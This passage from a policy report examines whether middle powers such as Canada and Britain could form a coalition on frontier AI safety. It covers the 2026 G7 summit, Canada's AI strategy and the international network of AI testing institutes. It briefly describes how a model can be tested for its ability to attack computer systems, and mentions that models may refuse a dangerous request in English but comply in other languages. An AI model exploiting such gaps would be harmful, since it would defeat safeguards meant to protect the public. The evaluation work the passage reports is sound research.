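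The way access was restored partly supports both sides. Everyone regained access to Fable 5, the commercial model, at the same time, but American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Leicht had allowed for this, saying that access to a model like Mythos would depend on whether foreign firms met security standards, probably set by the US government, that covered their ties to China. That condition may be reasonable, but a country that relies on Mythos to find flaws in its power grid would still have to wait for American approval.

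Parity is also a limited test, because a Canadian company that has built its product on Fable 5 loses money when the model disappears, whether or not its American competitors do too. Leicht himself accepts that if frontier AI matters as much as some people expect, and the Americans are as volatile as some fear, other countries would be secure only with a frontier model of their own.

### The lunch at Évian

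France, which hosted the summit, brought the heads of several AI companies into a working session with the G7 leaders for the first time. On the last day, 17 June, eleven chief executives had lunch with the leaders for more than two hours, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The executives included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, Arthur Mensch of France's Mistral AI and Aidan Gomez of Canada's Cohere. Bitter notes that there was an AI company from every G7 member, plus one from India, and takes this as a sign that the members other than the US did not want to depend on American technology.

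Lutnick also attended, five days after signing the order, but the suspension barely came up. Mensch told Politico that nobody addressed it "head-on", and Trump said afterwards that talks with Anthropic were going fine.

Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition that would shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC (The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Altman had a similar idea, a standing international body that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks (Quartz (2026)). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would lead the work on standards, and that creating them could help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" (Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026)). In effect,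 other countries would join an American-led standards process and could expect to keep access to the models in return.

Amodei wanted the US government to lead the coalition even though it had just shut down his newest products. His complaint about the order was mostly about procedure. In an essay published a few days before the order, he had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. He and the other American executives also had a commercial reason to want common standards. Mensch, whose company competes with theirs, warned that the surest way for a company to become "unassailable" in foreign markets was to own the standards.

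According to Politico, the participants were united mainly by concern about China. Victor Riparbelli, head of the British company Synthesia, said afterwards that the G7 and its allies had to band together to win the AI race. That goal is an awkward basis for a safety coalition, because countries that want to beat China can still agree on how to test a model but will find it much harder to agree to delay one.

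### Carney's reported answer

Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but the evidence is thin. BetaKit, The Next Web and Quartz all drew on CNBC's report. BetaKit wrote that he had agreed, while Quartz described him only as open to the idea. Lehane said that leaders from other countries accepted that the United States could lead, but he was speaking for a company that wanted this outcome.

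Even if the reports are accurate, Carney conceded little. No such coalition existed, and saying that the United States could lead one does not commit Canada to join it or stop Canada from forming another with different partners, which would fit the "variable geometry" of his Davos speech. He may also have seen little point in objecting in front of Trump while Canadians were waiting to get Fable 5 back. His answer is still a problem for people who hope that he will lead the middle powers, because he reportedly had no objection to a US-led coalition the day after specialists in Ottawa discussed an authority separate from Washington.

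### What the summit adopted

According to Brookings, the leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which created a coalition on frontier AI. The most detailed commitments on AI are in the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026). They include having chatbots adjust their language to a child's age and coordinating action against AI-generated sexual imagery of children.

The leaders mostly asked for more study of frontier models. They assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how such models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, as News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. Bitter quotes commitments to share data, to develop common standards for assessing AI models, and to exchange information "as appropriate" through the G7's group of cyber experts. None of these measures places a duty on developers.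 The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own voluntary code for AI developers from 2023, although their ministers had updated its reporting framework in May.

Two other ideas from the summit came closer to a coalition. French President Emmanuel Macron said the G7 would create a platform for democracies to define standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to work out the details. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models if Washington trusted them.

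### An American-led or a middle-power coalition

An American-led coalition has the clear advantage on access, because nearly all the companies whose models other countries want are American. Washington can also attract members quickly. On 25 and 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, it held a summit of Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Despite the order, ten new partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, and 34 countries signed a joint statement with the United States in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI (Brookings).

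A middle-power coalition has no frontier models to share. The best argument that it would help its members get access is Carney's point that countries are weak when they bargain alone, as they would if each applied separately to become a trusted partner. The coalition could instead ask for the same terms for all its members, such as published criteria and notice before a suspension. It would have more to offer if its members could supply something the developers need, such as data centres.

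The difference in enforcement is even greater. The US government removed two models from the world market in one evening, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No group of middle powers can do anything similar. But joining an American-led coalition would not give Canada or Japan a share of the US government's power. If they thought a model was dangerous and Washington disagreed, they could only ask it to act. A middle-power coalition would have weaker enforcement powers, but its members could decide for themselves when to use them, as the European Union can under the AI Act. Their rules could also apply to Chinese developers that sell to them, whereas export controls had no effect on Kimi K2.7.

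It is harder to judge whether other countries can trust Washington. The best case for relying on it is that it has started to take at least one danger seriously. The administration dismissed safety as "hand-wringing" in 2025 but was withdrawing models over a jailbreak in 2026. An agreement on frontier AI also can't achieve much without the US, which has most of the leading developers. The case against is that a secret framework, a disputed reason for the order and a public quarrel with Anthropic make American decisions hard to predict, even if the bad faith that some people in Ottawa suspected played no part. Middle powers would probably find it easier to agree on published rules, and a coalition that didn't set out to beat China could invite Chinese experts to help with testing. However, some middle powers aren't neutral either, because they have their own AI companies to promote.

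Independence is the strongest argument for a middle-power coalition. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that when governments treat access to models as a matter of national security, most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington have little say in it. An American-led coalition might give allies a voice in the standards, but it would leave the decision to suspend a model with Washington, where it was on 12 June. A middle-power coalition couldn't take over that decision, but it could reduce the damage by helping its members keep other suppliers ready and test models themselves, as long as developers remain free to share them.

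## Canada's claim to lead

The Government of Canada set out its ambitions most fully in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), or AI for All, which Carney launched in Toronto on 4 June 2026. In it, the government called Canada "uniquely positioned to lead" an alliance of democracies that would pool research, talent, compute and purchasing power. Djuric (2026), in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, read this as a bid to lead middle powers in building sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run under its own control and laws.

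An alliance to build AI differs from the authority over AI companies that specialists discussed in Ottawa twelve days later. Canada has assets for both but is better equipped for the alliance.

### Research and Cohere

Canada's best qualification is scientific. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that underlies today's models, owes much to researchers at Canadian universities. The Council on Foreign Relations cites AlexNet, an image-recognition system that Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built in Toronto, which showed how much better networks performed when trained on graphics processors. It also credits Yoshua Bengio's work on next-word prediction and on attention, a technique that lets a model give more weight to the most relevant parts of a text. Language models depend on both. Hinton and Bengio are now among the best-known people warning about advanced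 AI, so Canada's scientific reputation extends to safety.

In 2017, Canada became the first country to adopt a national AI strategy. The federal government put C$125 million into it, mostly for research chairs and three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The strategy aimed to keep scientists in the country and placed no duties on companies.

American firms bought Canadian research ventures, hired Canadian-trained researchers, and made most of the money from Canadian AI research. Google acquired Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013, and Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. According to Canadian government figures, nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered abroad. Canada's research record therefore gives it a hearing but not much leverage, because it can't withhold ideas that its scientists published years ago.

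Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, is the main exception. It builds models for businesses and governments and, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026), focuses less on consumers than OpenAI and Anthropic do. The government counts it among "only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", but Schwab and colleagues judge that it has not reached the frontier.

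On 29 October 2026, Carney announced at Mila that the government would buy a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion, alongside private investors including the American chip designer NVIDIA. According to *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister of Canada, Ottawa will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress. The company promised at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030, at least C$1.7 billion for computing infrastructure there, and a Canadian headquarters. It also promised to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies and tests advanced models.

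This last promise is the only one about safety, and it commits Cohere only to continue something it was already doing. Ottawa could have asked for more. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) had suggested that governments require their own AI companies to report how they manage risks, by law or as a condition of public funding. An investment of this size was an obvious occasion to try it. Cohere's models are probably less dangerous than those at the frontier, but a reporting requirement would have given Canada a working example to show its partners.

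### Compute and electricity

The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts the C$13 billion that Meta has committed to a single data centre in Alberta with Ottawa's C$2 billion for compute. The comparison gives a fair idea of scale, but the money is for different things. Meta is paying for one site under its own control. Ottawa's C$2 billion comes from a 2024 federal plan and covers both computing power and the expansion of commercial data centres, according to BetaKit's *Carney says new Major Projects Office will help*. Some of it goes to private firms, including C$240 million for Cohere.

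Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) reports a separate federal sum that is easy to confuse with this one. It is more than C$2 billion (about US$1.4 billion) in AI for All for programmes that spread the use of AI and teach people about it. The main sums for compute, companies and safety follow.

| Amount | Who pays | What it covers |
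|---|---|---|
| C$13 billion | Meta | One data centre in Alberta |
| More than C$2 billion | Federal government | Existing commitments to compute in Canada |
| C$700 million | Federal government | Additional affordable compute for small and medium-sized firms |
| Up to C$1.6 billion | Federal government | Shares in Cohere |
| At least C$1.7 billion | Cohere | Computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030 |
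| C$150 million | Federal government | Bengio's work on safer AI |
| C$50 million | Federal government | Expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute |

Even with the additional C$700 million, Ottawa's compute spending comes to about a fifth of what Meta plans to spend on one site. The government also hopes to attract private money, and is negotiating partnerships to provide 850 megawatts of Canadian-controlled capacity by 2030 (data centres are usually measured by the power they draw). But it cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5,500 megawatts by then, and it expects the largest cloud companies to supply much of that. Even if everything goes to plan, foreign companies could still own most of the AI compute in Canada.

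Electricity is a more promising asset, because developers need a lot of it. More than 83 percent of Canada's power comes from renewable and other low-emission sources, and the cold climate makes data centres cheaper to cool. A government could, in principle, offer land and power only to developers that agree to outside testing.

Ottawa is not well placed to negotiate this bargain, however. The provinces control most electricity generation, and Alberta is eager for data centres. The grid also has little spare capacity, and the government says Canada will have to double its electricity infrastructure by 2050. A company that disliked the terms could build in Texas instead. In AI for All, the government says only that it will welcome foreign data centres that bring "clear benefits for Canadians", and does not list safety testing among those benefits.

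### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's weakest point is its record on legislation. In June 2022, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill on privacy. The Act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess the risk of harm and biased results, take steps to reduce it, monitor whether those steps worked and keep records. They would also have had to publish a plain-language description of each system and notify the minister if serious harm was likely. Companies that broke these rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The penalties were higher for criminal offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm.

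The Act left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell from the text whether it applied to them. Critics called the Act vague and complained that the government had not consulted the public before drafting it. They also objected that the same minister would have been responsible for both promoting and policing the AI industry.

ChatGPT came out a few months after the bill was introduced and made some of it look dated. In late 2023, while a parliamentary committee was studying the bill, the government proposed amendments that covered general-purpose systems and in effect rewrote the Act. The committee had not finished by 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and prorogued Parliament. That ended the session and, with it, every government bill that had not passed, including this one.

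The House of Commons approved the Act in principle in April 2023, and Parliament never voted it down. Its failure reflects poor drafting and bad timing more than a decision against regulating AI, and a better bill might have passed.

Carney's government has not introduced a comprehensive AI bill. In June 2025, soon after he became AI minister, Solomon said that Canada would not adopt comprehensive regulation alone, according to da Mota and colleagues. This is a good reason to want a coalition, because if ten countries adopted the same duties at once, a developer would find it harder to punish any one of them by leaving. But someone has to propose the duties, and Canada has no statute to offer as a draft. It also has no regulator with a general power to demand a developer's safety results, so it can't require the disclosures that Bengio wants.

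Because Canada has no AI act of its own to defend in a negotiation, other countries might accept it as a neutral chair more readily than they would accept the European Union. This is a modest qualification, though, and many other countries share it.

### AI for All

The 2026 strategy is mainly a plan to get Canadians to use AI. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used it to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants 60 percent to do so by 2034. The government attributes the gap to low literacy and low trust. In an international survey it cites, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

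Ottawa mostly treats that last figure as an obstacle to adoption, though a government could also take it as a mandate to restrain developers. Ottawa calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust" and argues that a country that protects its people can move faster with AI. This may well be true of faulty medical software or fraudulent chatbots, but it is less convincing for frontier models, where making AI safer might require a developer to move more slowly.

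The government's firmest promises on safety concern harm to individuals. It says it will modernise privacy law and introduce online safety laws that would give people legal tools against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), make chatbots safer and hold those responsible for online harm to account. The laws would create binding duties once Parliament passed them.

The measures that bear on frontier models are much softer. The AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million to track risks, do research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of models. The government also promises to:

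- work with frontier developers and other countries to protect critical systems from cyberattacks
- support ways of marking AI-generated content
- create a certification programme that helps buyers recognise trustworthy products
- renew funding for work on AI standards.

None of these actions requires a developer to hand over a model for testing, report an incident or delay a release. The C$50 million for the institute matches what the strategy sets aside for a programme to help artists and other creators use AI.

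The government is more ambitious on sovereignty. It wants to build important capabilities at home where possible, and otherwise share them with allies or buy them. It plans a public supercomputer and a C$500 million fund that can take stakes in Canadian AI companies. It also wants infrastructure that no foreign government could restrict or shut off. Carney published that aim eight days before Lutnick's order cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

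In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada wants to expand. Its main purpose is to give members an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. Members are to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure and do joint research. The alliance is also meant to align members' approaches to safety and set shared standards for evaluating models, which are the aims most relevant to a safety coalition.

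The government describes its ideal coalition as one of "aligned democracies", but it has been less selective in practice. It says that Canada signed twenty economic and defence partnerships in a year, eleven of which cover AI, and its list of partners includes the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The Emirates are also a source of money for Canadian data centres. This flexibility fits Carney's "variable geometry" and suggests that Canada would let a useful partner join even if it were not a democracy.

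The Canadian Press called the strategy light on timelines and details, in an article reprinted as Darpan Magazine's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations reports other complaints that the plan is largely voluntary, that nobody is responsible for coordinating national security across its six parts, and that it assumes people who learn about AI will come to trust it. That assumption is questionable, since Hinton and Bengio know more about AI than almost anyone and are deeply worried by it.

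### Dependence on the United States

Any Canadian government that wanted to impose binding duties on AI developers would have to consider how the US government might respond. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States in 2024, and the two countries have been in a trade war since 2025. Canadian companies and government departments also rely on American cloud services. At the launch of AI for All, Carney said most of the data used in AI crosses the border (Newsday, 2026).

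Canada's digital services tax has already tested how the country behaves when it tries to make American technology companies pay for something. The tax was a 3 percent levy on what large technology firms earn from Canadian users. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June 2025, and Carney's government dropped it two days later, just before the first payments were due.

Canada gave way so quickly over a small tax that it would have trouble convincing its partners it would resist US pressure over a frontier model. A tax is different from a safety rule, though, and Carney may have judged that a trade deal was worth more. The partners could resist more easily by acting together, since Trump would then have to threaten all of them, although that has not always deterred him.

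Ministers acknowledge that Canada still needs the United States. "Sovereignty is not solitude," Solomon told a technology conference in Vancouver, adding that Canada would continue to do business with the United States (Koetsier, *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But 'Sovereignty Is Not Solitude'*). In September 2026 he warned that if Canada did not build AI at home, it would have to "rent" it from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours, AI minister says*). Both remarks are about where Canada gets its AI, and a government can reduce its dependence on American AI without asking American developers to do anything differently.

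### Leading or joining

In September 2026, Carney said it would make sense to have a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. On 22 September, Solomon said he had discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts and that the new body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

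The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. The board monitors risks to the world's financial system and recommends rules, which its members adopt through their own laws, though it can't force them to. Its members include the United States, China and most other large economies. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018, so he knows better than most leaders how a body without legal powers can still influence regulators.

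A board built on this model would therefore be a global forum rather than a middle-power coalition. If it needed American consent, it might never start, since the United States was rejecting AI regulation at the United Nations that same week. Carney could begin with willing countries and let the United States join later, but in the remarks the Canadian press reported, neither he nor Solomon said they would.

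The next day, reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was taking a leading role in the effort. He pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and described Canada as working "alongside" its partners. He instead used the word "leading" about the C$150 million that Canada is investing in Bengio's attempt to build safer AI (Karadeglija). This is a substantial sum for safety research, three times what AI for All gives the AI Safety Institute. But it is a bet on one scientist's programme, and it does not require other countries to change anything.

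David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, offers a more coherent account of the government's approach. He was justice minister when the government introduced the failed Act, which he now describes as "edging more towards the European model". In his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he explains why Canada gave up on a single AI law and chose three tracks instead, one of which is forming coalitions on particular issues. He thinks the "real digital divide" is between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one, because no government has as much computing power as those companies.

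If Lametti is right about the divide, governments have a common interest despite their rivalries, and Canada was sensible to take its idea for a board to the G7. His approach also makes leadership less important, because Canada can lead on one issue and follow on another. The weakness is that a coalition can't easily substitute for a law. Members have to carry out whatever they agree on, and most agreements about what companies must do require legislation at home.

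Canada's actions since September are consistent with being an active member. In October, Carney appointed an advisory council on AI that includes Bengio. Carney's office listed competitiveness, AI adoption, digital infrastructure and research as examples of the council's topics, but did not mention safety (Hemmadi, 2026, *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*). In November, Canada signed the Paris Call along with other governments and companies such as Anthropic and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

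A week later, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Carney urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI. He reportedly proposed monitoring methods and a way to share lessons from incidents. He had met Xi Jinping the day before, and the Canadian account of that meeting included an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)). Few middle-power leaders can raise AI risk with both Trump and Xi, and this access may be Carney's most useful personal asset.

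Canada can fairly claim to lead the Sovereign Technology Alliance, together with Germany. On AI safety, it has proposed an institution, funded research and signed the same documents as other countries. It has therefore done more than join other countries' efforts, but it has not yet given other governments a draft agreement and a deadline for accepting it.

### The landmine treaty of 1997

Canada has led a coalition of willing states before. In the mid-1990s, UN negotiations on anti-personnel landmines worked by consensus, so any reluctant state could block a ban. In October 1996, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Austria wrote the first draft. Canada, Norway, South Africa and other willing states organised the talks alongside the International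 Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities. At the final negotiations in Oslo, decisions needed only a two-thirds vote, and the delegates rejected the exceptions that the United States wanted. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

More than 160 states eventually joined the Ottawa Treaty and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines. Legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and even the United States followed parts of the treaty for years. The ban has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian attack.

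Carney could copy Axworthy's method by setting a date, starting with willing states and giving nobody a veto. But each member of the landmine treaty could keep its promise by destroying its own stockpile. Middle powers would be trying to restrain models that American and Chinese companies build, so their promises would achieve little unless those companies needed something from them. Mines were also cheap and of limited military value to most signatories, whereas nearly every government that might join an AI coalition wants better access to frontier models.

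## Government AI testing institutes and the UK–Canada partnership

A network of government bodies that test AI models is the closest thing to a standing middle-power coalition on AI safety. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network places no duties on developers. Even Britain, which has the best-funded institute, can test unreleased American models only when the companies agree and the US government doesn't object.

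### The international network

Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a group of governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Germany and Italy belonged to the Seoul group but have no seats of their own in the network, whereas Kenya does.

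In December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name suits a modest purpose, since governments can agree to measure a model without agreeing to act on the results. It probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

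The US testing centre, part of the standards agency NIST, hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later, NIST (2026) wrote that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The Commerce Department had said in 2025 that the centre would also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The United States is therefore unlikely to let the network become the authority over AI companies that people discussed in Ottawa.

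The network had held three joint testing exercises by July 2025. In the second, Singapore, Japan and Britain led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in another language. In the third exercise, which was about AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led on cybersecurity, the department reports.

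The members used these exercises to improve their tests, not to certify any model as safe. Two institutes can test the same model as an agent and reach different conclusions, because the result depends on which tools the tester provides, how long the agent may work and how the tester scores a half-finished task. If they agree on a method, a small institute can rely on a larger one's results instead of repeating the work. The most practical product so far is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing that covers how to set objectives and choose tests.

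The AI Security Institute lists participants in the third exercise from every member except the United States, and the Australian account of the second also omits the United States. So middle powers have already tested AI together without the United States. They worked on questions of method, which required no leverage over anyone. The governments behind the Paris Call of November 2026 also gave the network a role.

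### How an institute evaluates a model

An evaluation before release begins with an agreement that the developer will let the institute test a new model early, sometimes weeks before the public can use it. Reuters reported that Britain's institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had described as unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute's job was to find out whether the model was a large advance, whatever Anthropic's motives for saying so.

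The testers then choose tasks that represent the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds used to test Mythos. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

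The institute has run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so these scores can be compared with those of earlier models. In the network simulation, Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing power, so an attacker with more of it might do better than the testers did.

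The testers then have to judge what the scores mean outside the laboratory. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given network access. The simulation had no human defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. It published these limits with the results and advised organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs. A hospital or bank can act on this advice without knowing anything else about the model.

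If a model tests badly, the institute can tell the developer, warn ministers and advise the public. Developers often have good reason to listen. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. But the institute can't order a developer to fix them or delay a launch, and Schwab and colleagues found that most evaluation bodies cannot act on their results. Anthropic itself decided to limit who could use Mythos Preview. In June the US government forced two later Anthropic models off the market over a disputed jailbreak. The British institute had no comparable power in April, although its evidence about Mythos was much fuller.

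Test results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the cyber abilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether this was a one-time jump. In April, Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site, but a newer version soon completed all of the institute's attack simulations. Once a model passes every test, the testers can no longer measure how much better the next one is. An institute therefore has to keep building harder tests, and it needs frequent access to new models to know how hard to make them.

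### The British and Canadian institutes compared

Both institutes belong to government departments that also promote the AI industry. They differ a good deal in size and in what they do.

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| Budget | Grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million | C$50 million over five years at its founding; C$50 million for expansion in AI for All |
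| Staff | In-house technical specialists, who accept less than private-sector pay | Officials, with outside scientists helping to lead the research |
| Access to models | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, usually covering tests before release | Research cooperation with Cohere |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The British taskforce started with more than three times the Canadian institute's first five-year budget. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The money has given Britain influence over how others test AI. Evaluators in the United States and several national institutes use Inspect, the free testing software that the British institute wrote. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that ten other countries have set up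 similar institutes, often with British help.

Canada's institute relies more on outside researchers than Britain's does. Scientists at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which also runs part of the national AI strategy, help to lead the institute's work. This makes sense for a country whose main strength in AI is its universities, but Canada has less practice than Britain at testing unreleased models under time pressure.

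Neither the British nor the Canadian institute has the legal power to compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need new legislation to give its institute that power. The European Union is the exception among the network's middle-power members, because the AI Act lets its AI Office demand information and evaluate models itself.

### Agreements with Britain and Australia

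In 2025, Canada contributed C$1 million through CIFAR to the Alignment Project, a British fund for research into making AI systems safe and reliable. That was about 3 percent of the C$29 million total reported in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Other contributors included Amazon's cloud business and a Silicon Valley venture fund. Bengio joined the advisory board. Canadian scientists may well get more than C$1 million back in grants and computing time, but Britain designed and runs the project.

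The two governments renewed their wider partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, while Solomon was visiting London. It builds on an agreement from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office, they will work in three areas:

- **Standards.** They will develop compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise practices the other has approved, and look for areas where common international standards are possible.
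- **Information.** They will share more about security problems, using the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, for sensitive reports.
- **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on frontier models, new risks and ways of testing.

The governments use weaker wording for the most expensive work, saying only that they are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They announced no budget or deadline, and they didn't commit to giving Canadian testers access to the unreleased models that British testers see. Canada lacks this access more than anything else, but Britain may not be able to offer it because the models belong to the developers.

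Using Five Eyes channels makes sense because a report on how to misuse a model needs protection. But the United States, Australia and New Zealand also belong to the Five Eyes, while France, Germany and Japan do not. If a middle-power coalition kept its most important findings in these channels, the United States would receive them before France did.

Canada has a similar agreement with Australia. Officials signed a memorandum of understanding on exchanging information, researching how to reduce the risks of advanced AI and supporting recognised methods of evaluation, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The two countries had already worked together on a research agenda about AI-generated content. They announced the memorandum around the time of Carney's visit to Australia and said they would carry it out through their AI safety institutes, although Australia had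 not yet opened its own.

Agreements like these are easy to make because neither side gives up much, but they are still useful. If Australian and Canadian testers already know each other and use the same methods, their governments can compare evidence quickly when a dangerous model appears. A government that wanted binding duties would have to negotiate a different kind of agreement.

### The White House request

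Events in September 2026 showed how easily Britain could lose its access to new AI models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the institute's second blow that month. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to American organisations.

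Stan reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". But British testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or the American review had come first that time.

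The American reason has some merit, because if a model can find unknown flaws in a country's power grid, its government will want time to repair them before more people have the model. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute exists to find such problems. Canada and Kenya have little reason to expect an exception if Washington would not make one for Britain.

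The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the length of the interruption at 17 days. The episode partly answered a question that the unpublished American release scheme had left open. A foreign institute needs at least Washington's tacit consent as well as the developer's, and Washington can withdraw its consent with a request that has no legal force.

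### Britain's case for leading

The idea of Britain and Canada leading a group of middle powers is older than Carney's speech at Davos. RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance*, a 2024 commentary by Ann Fitz-Gerald, Carsten Maple and Halyna Padalko, proposed that the two countries build a coalition of "middle economies" to set standards for AI. It suggested the Netherlands, Australia, South Korea, New Zealand and Japan as possible partners. It argued mainly that other countries trusted Britain and Canada, which had stable institutions and good universities. It offered much less explanation of why an AI company would follow the coalition's standards.

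By April 2026, when Kendall promised to work with other middle powers, Britain could offer something more concrete, its evaluation of Mythos. Kendall added that working with them should not weaken the country's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. She had good reason for caution, because five American hyperscalers control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute. But Britain will find it hard to lead a coalition into a dispute with the United States if it begins by reassuring Washington.

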